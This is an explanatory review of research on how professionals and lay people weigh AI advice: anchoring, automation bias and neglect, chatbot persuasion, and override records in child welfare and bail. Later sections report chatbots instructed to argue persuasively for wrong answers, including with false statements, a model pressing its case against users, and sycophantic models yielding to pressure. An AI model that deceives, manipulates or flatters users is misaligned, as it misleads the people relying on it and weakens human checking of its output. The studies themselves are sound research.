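A wrong suggestion can mislead people whoever makes it. People who see a number before settling on their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Researchers measure the pull of a suggestion by its *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the AI and 1 if they adopt its figure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, although moving halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate.

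In their own experiment with pathology experts, described earlier, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their first estimate, and more when time was short. The 38 switches that made an estimate worse were about 7% of the total, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found for other medical systems. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it left the final answers further from the truth. Even so, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it.

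None of this shows that the AI influenced people more than a colleague would have. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested that with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers, marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. A label attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

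When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Using a regression, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%, somewhat more than the raw difference. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

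The AI label added little to an error that was already large. The suggested grade was three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had set it corrected only about half of the error. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the effect of anchoring alone is unknown, but it may well have been several times the effect of the label.

It is also unclear why only harsh grades had this effect. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Rigissa Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability and responsibility statistically account for more than half of the effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after they had graded the exercise, and someone who had just left a harsh grade in place may have rated the grader more highly to justify it. On average, teachers also rated the AI less favourably than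 the human colleague in both the harsh and lenient conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades. Schools may well choose these teachers to introduce AI and check its work.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, compared an AI with a familiar test instead of a person, and got the opposite result. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They did both again after some saw the result of a dipstick (a urine test strip) and others saw the prediction of a hypothetical AI tool with exactly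 the same accuracy. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI.

The physicians who did use the AI misread its predictions. The dipstick test detects 81% of infections but also comes back positive for 42% of people who don't have one. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises it to about 66% and a negative result lowers it to about 25%, so a negative result changes the estimate more. The physicians allowed for this with the dipstick, but they treated the AI's positive and negative predictions as equally informative. As a result, they didn't lower their estimates enough after a negative prediction, and they prescribed more antibiotics than colleagues who had seen a negative dipstick.

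Some physicians saw both a dipstick result and an AI prediction. Huang and colleagues told them that the prediction already took the result into account, but the physicians still responded to the dipstick almost as if it were new information.

The Danish comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI as cleanly as the Greek one. Doctors learn to use dipsticks in training, but nobody had used this AI before, so they might have been just as wary of any new test. Many said they didn't understand the tool or how it turned data into a diagnosis, which would be a reasonable cause for caution in a real clinic.

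### Experts who give AI too little weight

Other experiments have also found experts who relied on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. They used an existing AI's predictions, including its mistakes, and planted no errors. Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI did not have the history. Most of the conditions the radiologists assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinions of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answers.

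The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the clinical history did, as we would expect if operators help most when they have information the system lacks.

The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. Automation neglect can't fully explain the results, though. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone who merely gives good advice too little weight still does better than someone who gets none, but the radiologists did worse with the AI's help in some kinds of case, particularly when the AI was uncertain.

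They attribute the harm to double counting. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely with the disease as without it. Seeing the shadow raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If an AI then flags the same shadow, its warning adds no information, but a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:9, or 64%. Even a radiologist who gives the warning half the weight it would deserve on its own ends up at about 47%. People can therefore give an AI's prediction too little weight and still judge less accurately after seeing it.

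Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. They would send very few to a radiologist assisted by the AI, which is how hospitals normally use such systems.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then showed them an AI's answers and let them revise their own. Five of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, but not which answers were wrong. Because they answered before seeing the AI's judgment, the results show how they responded when it disagreed with them.

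| | Switched to the AI's answer | Did not switch | Share switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, dermatologist wrong at first (1,384 cases) | 139 | 1,245 | 10% |
| AI wrong, dermatologist right at first (569 cases) | 82 | 487 | 14% |

The dermatologists relied far too little on the AI. When it contradicted them, they kept 86% of their right answers but an even larger share of their wrong ones, so their resistance did not reflect sound judgement. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, whereas accepting every output would have raised it to 79%.

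The scoring may exaggerate this effect. The dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted anything from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 50 after the AI correctly indicated cancer therefore counted as not switching, despite a 30-point shift. Moving from 65 to 55 after the AI wrongly indicated a benign lesion counted as giving up a right answer.

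More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, and those who trusted it more were more likely to accept both its right and wrong answers. Neither interest in technology nor confidence in handling it made a measurable difference, so the Greek finding about technologically confident teachers may not hold for other professions.

The procedure could explain some of the difference from Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, who saw the suggestion before answering. People who have just recorded a judgement may be reluctant to abandon it. If so, asking operators to decide first would make them less likely to follow good advice as well as bad.

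In a more realistic setting, physicians were much better at telling good advice from bad. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, charts, monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of two sepsis treatments, saw an AI's recommendation, and chose again. Each physician saw six recommendations, two of which were unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In some of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, which worked only 5% of the time.

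The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. Eye-tracking showed that physicians looked at the AI's screen more when a recommendation was unsafe, but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They probably recognised the danger from the dose itself. A dose only slightly too high would have been harder to spot, and checking it would have required the chart.

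Their caution could also be a drawback with a better system. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop about 8 of them, along with about 287 safe ones. Some of those 287 patients would still get an equally good dose, because there is often more than one reasonable way to treat sepsis, but the interruptions would take up a lot of physicians' time.

### What the simulations leave out

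Planted-error experiments need enough errors to measure, so their systems are wrong far more often than a hospital or court would want.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka (students with the aid) | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | 21% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | 47% |

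In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, judged 21 recommendations drafted with a chatbot, 11 of which were wrong. After each decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the right ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, which suggests that some of them had doubts but accepted the advice anyway. But a clinic would soon stop using a system that was wrong more often than right, so the experiment is weak evidence of how nurses treat a system they have good reason to keep.

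A high error rate could distort the results in either direction. People who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, in which case the experiments understate automation bias. But someone who follows a system that is wrong 25% of the time in the laboratory will make many more mistakes there than in a workplace where it is wrong 1% of the time.

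The share of planted errors that people accept is therefore weak evidence of whether a system does more harm than good. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' study. This alone lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. The AI makes up for the loss if it raises detection of the other nine in ten by about 3.6 points.

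A Swedish trial suggests that the gains from AI support can be larger than the losses. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them. The experimental evidence that wrong suggestions harm accuracy comes from single studies or weak designs, so the review treats it as a reason for further research.

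Planted errors also lack the patterns of real ones. Küper and colleagues chose at random which images their AI would get wrong, so a dermatologist had no way to learn when to distrust it. A real system may fail repeatedly on dark skin, poor photographs or a rare type of tumour, and someone who uses it every day could learn to recognise this. They could equally become used to its mistakes. An hour-long experiment can't show which is more likely.

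The stakes were also low. Goulas and colleagues gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, and no pupil received the grades. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study could not hurt anyone by withholding the drug. People might check more carefully when a real patient could die, but they might also defer more when they could lose their job for overriding the AI. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists financial incentives for accuracy and found that the radiologists still combined the AI's predictions badly with their own judgement.

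Most of these experiments also left participants completely free to reject an output. Nobody needed a physician's signature to override the system, as Beebe did, or had a supervisor who insisted on the protocol, as Hart did. The "nurse" in Festor and colleagues' ward argued for the AI's recommendation but had no authority over the physicians, who almost always refused. The experiments can show whether people notice a wrong output and choose to reject it, but not how often they would accept one at work because rejecting it was too difficult.

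## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong answers

In most of the experiments described so far, all participants saw the system's score, label or grade and could only accept or reject it. Chatbot users decide whether to ask, get reasons along with the answer, and can dispute it.

A chatbot's reasons give an operator something to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw points out that a human expert's advice usually comes with hesitations and qualifications, which prompt people to question it, whereas chatbots show few of these.

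Optional use also makes the experiments harder to design. People probably ask more often when they don't know the answer, so simply comparing those who asked with those who didn't would confuse the chatbot's influence with the question's difficulty. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw says that showing people a ready-made AI answer is no substitute for letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant.

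### Physicians and flawed diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included training in how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

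Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases.

These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, and all six cases were equally hard, the group given flawed answers had the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of those three. The physicians therefore resisted many of the errors but missed enough to lower their accuracy. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study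 by the same researchers, tested cues about accuracy as another remedy.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that flawed recommendations are worse than good ones, but not that they are worse than none. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 that scored 50 physicians on similar criteria. Those with only conventional resources had a median score of 74%, close to the flawed group's average in Pakistan. Three good recommendations may therefore have made up for three bad ones, though this is weak evidence because the physicians were different and the cases may have been too.

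Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague would have misled the physicians too. If so, the trial measured the effect of bad advice, and "automation bias" is too strong a term for it. They also argue that the right response to a recommendation depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the physician and whether the two make the same mistakes.

The 2024 trial illustrates the first condition. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, barely better than physicians without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access would probably have done better if they had deferred to the model more, and training them to be suspicious of it could have lowered their scores.

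A physician's review can add more when the physician and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If they give the same wrong answers in the same 10 cases, they never disagree, and the review catches nothing. If they are wrong in 10 different cases each, they disagree in 20, and a physician who could always tell which answer was right would make no mistakes. Researchers can learn little about this overlap from planted errors, because they choose which cases the AI gets wrong.

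Researchers could test whether AI is the cause by repeating Goulas and colleagues' label experiment with physicians and adding a group that gets no recommendation. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label added only a little to the error. To test whether physicians defer too much, researchers would need to include the model's own mistakes, at the rate it normally makes them, and record each physician's diagnosis before showing the recommendation.

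The objection is sound, but it matters less to a hospital that relies on its physicians to catch a chatbot's mistakes. The hospital needs to know how many mistakes the physicians miss, whatever the cause. One model can also give the same bad advice to thousands of people, far more than a colleague usually reaches.

Copying was less evident in one trial with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose consultations had chatbot support with those of physicians whose consultations did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. But the trial included no planted errors, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

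### Puzzles with a chatbot to hand

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants solved seven such puzzles, and most could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer on a random subset of puzzles and the right answer on the rest, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table shows how often they adopted its answer when they did.

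| Experiment | Condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (359 people) | No time limit | 93% | 80% |
| 2 (485 people) | No time limit | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% |
| 3 (450 people) | No payment or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | Payment and feedback | 92% | 58% |

In the first experiment, a third of the participants had no chatbot and got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Their confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for those without a chatbot, and it did not fall measurably if they happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

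The 80% in the first row overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. People without a chatbot got 46% right. If people who had one but didn't consult it did equally well, those who consulted it must have got about 19% right when it was wrong. On that assumption, the wrong answer changed the result in about 27 of 100 cases. The true effect may be smaller, because the people who consulted the chatbot may have been more likely to struggle anyway.

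In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants. Because they received both payment and feedback, it is unclear which helped. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and payment and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42% to 64%. Both increases were about 22 percentage points, so people may have thought harder about every puzzle without becoming warier of the chatbot.

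### Whether people surrendered

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, in which someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge, as when using a calculator.

The participants didn't know the chatbot was wrong half the time, so following it was less foolish than it sounds. Their experience of ordinary chatbots had probably led them to expect far fewer errors, and only those who received feedback in the third experiment had a direct way to find out the error rate.

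Even at that error rate, someone who copied every answer from the chatbot would have got about half the puzzles right, slightly more than most groups managed on their own.

| Experiment and condition | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy with the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 46% | 51% |
| 2: no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% |
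| 3: payment and feedback | 64% | 63% |

The 51% figure averages the results for right and wrong answers, and some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the chatbot seems to have helped a little wherever people working alone were right less than half the time. It didn't help the group that could solve 64% alone. A source that is right half the time is useful to people who do worse than that, but it helps others only if they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

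The experiments also measured what people answered, not how carefully they thought. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted adopting its answer as surrender (73% of cases across the studies) and replacing it with the right answer as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Because the puzzles were designed to mislead, someone could easily read the explanation, work through the puzzle and come to believe the wrong answer, and this would still count as surrender. The measure would also miss anyone who copied a right answer without thinking.

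The term "surrender" fits some of the participants. Rejections of wrong answers more than doubled when people had money at stake and knew their results, so some people in the other group could presumably have caught the errors they accepted if they had tried harder. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also less affected by wrong answers. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when a system is more accurate than the person. "Deference" is a safer word for what they observed because it doesn't imply how much thought people gave to the answers.

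*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) comes closer to showing a loss of judgement. It notes that following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to tell whether someone who follows it has stopped thinking or has sensibly divided the work. The experiment therefore used systematically unreliable advice and let people decline to answer. They said "I don't know" less often when they had the advice, even though it was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. Operators who stop and ask for help when they are unsure could lose that habit if a chatbot always gives them an answer.

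### What conversation adds

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of conversational text, but one has since appeared. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five with an adviser. The researchers told the AI advisers to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed them to make false statements. The results therefore show how much a chatbot can mislead people when someone wants it to, which may be more than a chatbot would mislead them by mistake.

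One experiment challenged 420 students on the correct answer each had been most confident in. Their average confidence in it was 95%. Some students had a conversation in which GPT-4.5 argued against that answer, while others saw a single line stating a wrong one. After the conversation, 42% adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the single line. The conversation added fluent language, reasons and an exchange all at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the difference.

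Before this last question, the students had discussed four others, on which the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Only some students learned the correct answer after each of the four. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer on the last question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Single line, with feedback | Single line, no feedback |
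|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust a chatbot that gave bad advice, but the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to students who received none. However, students who had learned from feedback that the chatbot was right four times were the most likely to give up a correct answer of their own the fifth time. Caseworkers and physicians often learn the outcome months later or never, so their position is closer to that of the students without feedback.

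People who get no feedback on a chatbot's answers may judge it by how consistent those answers are. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on a chatbot that gave inconsistent responses, while the correctness of its responses had no detectable effect. Contradictions are a useful warning sign, but a chatbot that repeats the same mistake every time doesn't contradict itself.

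Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When arguing for a wrong answer on the last question, GPT-5 convinced 63% of the people who had disagreed with it, and human advisers convinced 33%. But the advisers were other participants with no special expertise, arguing for whichever answer the researchers gave them, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. A knowledgeable colleague might have been much more persuasive, so this doesn't show that people defer to a chatbot because it is a chatbot.

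People who were more confident in their first answer were better at telling true claims from false ones. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% confident. An unsure operator may therefore be about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as a right one, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

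### What happens when the user objects

Arguing with a chatbot is a good way to test its answer only if its reply depends on whether it was right. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of management consultants, found that GPT-4 argued harder when challenged. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the model appealed to logic, trust and emotion and produced large amounts of unrequested data. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." Accounts of the study differ on the number of consultants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, while *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* (Ferrazzi and Smith) gives 72.

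That conclusion goes too far. Stephen Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, the recommendation the model defended was not necessarily a mistake.

Newer models often give in to users who challenge their answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini answer factual questions, then had a simulated user repeatedly challenge it and support a different answer. Its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% when it was told to judge claims on their merits and change its answer only for new evidence or a valid reason, and 8.7% when it was told to put agreement first.

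Instructions and the choice of model also mattered in Jones and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5, told to defend its assigned answer, did not openly concede in any of 702 conversations. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer. The company that sets up a chatbot therefore partly decides whether it argues or gives way, and users usually can't see the instructions.

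Challenging a chatbot is not a very useful way to check its answer if the chatbot gives in easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user presented it as a rebuttal than when the models judged the two positions neutrally. They were also more likely to accept a rebuttal that included reasoning, even when the reasoning was flawed.

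Suppose a user disputes 100 of a chatbot's answers, 80 of which are right. If the chatbot withdraws 30% of the right answers (24) and 60% of the wrong ones (12), two-thirds of the answers it withdraws were right, even though it is twice as likely to withdraw a wrong answer. A user who takes each withdrawal as proof that they were right will usually be mistaken.

Concessions were much more informative in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where the models were instructed to hold their position. The models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer and in one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. Nearly half of the concessions were on a question about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its tenth-day size. The model had to argue for day 5, but the correct answer is day 9. Among people who had disagreed with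 the model, 8% adopted its assigned answer when it conceded, compared with 71% when it didn't.

There is less evidence on how these replies affect people's later willingness to object. Being talked into wrong answers did not by itself make people more resistant. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, which gave feedback, an always-wrong chatbot persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it during the first conversation and 35% during the fourth. There was no such decline in the second experiment, which gave no feedback.

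A chatbot that sticks to its position can lose users' approval even when it is more accurate. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 198 use it for feedback on emails. Participants rated the version instructed to judge claims on their merits as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. Lower trust might make people more willing to object next time, or they might switch to a more agreeable chatbot. In the policy discussions, the version instructed to judge claims on their merits was more likely than the uninstructed one to make people less confident in their opinions, but no more likely to change those opinions.

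People seem to like chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people clearly prefer unconditional validation, although Naveed and Fain found that making an already agreeable model more agreeable did not significantly improve its ratings. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. When the AI gave them examples that fitted their guess, they became more confident but were less likely to find the rule. Users of such a chatbot may still be willing to disagree with it, but they learn nothing from doing so.

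A chatbot could also respond to an objection by saying how sure it is. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain tested this. The closest evidence Jones and colleagues cite is an experiment from 2000 by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received advice as a best estimate with a range. The participants learned which advisers were good without being told the right dates, perhaps partly because a wide range suggested that an adviser didn't know. A chatbot that answered an objection with "I'm about 60% sure" could give an operator a similar clue, if it was right about 60% of the time when it said so.

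## Override records from courts, child welfare and policing

Unlike experiments, administrative records can show how often trained professionals accept an output when a real child or defendant is at stake. Courts, police forces and welfare agencies store scores and decisions for tens of thousands of cases, often over several years.

Override records usually don't show whether the score or the operator was right. If a tool puts a woman's risk of another assault at 5% and her husband then attacks her, the score may still have been correct, since we would expect an attack on one in 20 women with that score. The decision also affects the outcome, because police protect women with high scores and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The records seldom include what the operator thought before seeing the score. Researchers therefore need a chance event, such as a software fault, or a way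 to estimate what would have happened if the operator had decided differently.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 for workers on its child-abuse hotline, who decide which calls to investigate. The tool uses county records to estimate each child's chance of being removed from home and of being the subject of another call. It converts both estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the family. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the call for "mandatory" investigation, though the worker can still close the call if a supervisor approves.

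The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so some families' scores were wrong, though most were still close to the correct figure. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have produced with correct data, whether or not it matched the real danger to the child.

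They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Calls with a flag only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

Among calls with the same displayed score, workers were about twice as likely to investigate those whose scores were too low, so they were not simply following the display. When the fault hid a score that should have triggered a flag, they investigated about as often as when the flag appeared, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They seem to have avoided many omission errors.

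The workers had information that the tool had lost. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the family's correct history. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these advantages mattered, or whether workers hired after the launch would have done as well. The tool displayed only a score, not the data behind it. Displaying the data might have exposed the fault, but workers might then have thought they didn't need to open the original records.

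The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later reanalysis by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), weakens part of this. The fault did not affect families at random, so those whose scores were too low may have been in more obvious danger than other families with the same correct score. Workers may have responded to an alarming call without suspecting that the score was wrong. They still didn't blindly follow the displayed scores, but their decisions are weaker evidence that they could spot a wrong one.

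The reanalysis also included only 41 calls with a wrong flag. If the earlier figure of 57% is based on a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the nine-point gap between wrong flags and all flags could be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that the wrong flags misled workers. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and that these investigations were less likely than similar ones to lead to services. Neither result met their 1% threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, it may be because workers needed a supervisor's permission to close a flagged call but could investigate a low-scoring one on their own authority. The same workers, using the same tool, could then make few omission errors but rather more commission errors.

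The workers' decisions also affected the racial gap in investigation rates. If the county had investigated the calls with the highest displayed scores, at the same overall rate, it would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls, a gap of 15 points. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. The gap had also been nine points before the county began using the tool, so the workers kept it from widening but did not narrow it.

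### Judges who override a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who overrode a tool that, unlike the call workers', was working. The data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommends detention only for those with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants.

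Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. The many releases against its advice suggest that judges were not concerned only with avoiding blame. But because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, slightly more than half of all overrides were still in the harsher direction. Some of these may not have been deliberate, because the study counts defendants as detained if they could not pay the bail the judge set. The override rate therefore depends partly on how much money defendants had.

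To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers had to account for how many people each judge released. A judge who detains 25% of defendants may see fewer missed court dates and new arrests than one who detains 5%, without being any better at judging risk. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with the 80 the algorithm ranks as safest. If 13 of the people the judge released miss court or are arrested again, but only 11 of the algorithm's 80 would have, the judge did worse than the algorithm.

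The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the defendants they released should have behaved much as that whole group would. The researchers extrapolated from the trend across all the judges to estimate what would happen if every defendant in the group went free.

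The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' decisions added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, although the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly 100%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have got into trouble if the judges had released everyone. Among those the judges did release, 15.9% got into trouble. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the judges were detaining people who were safer than average. Since the judges detained 17% of defendants, the figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have got into trouble if released. This estimate is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the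 14.7% would change it by about six points.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no measurable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in this group.

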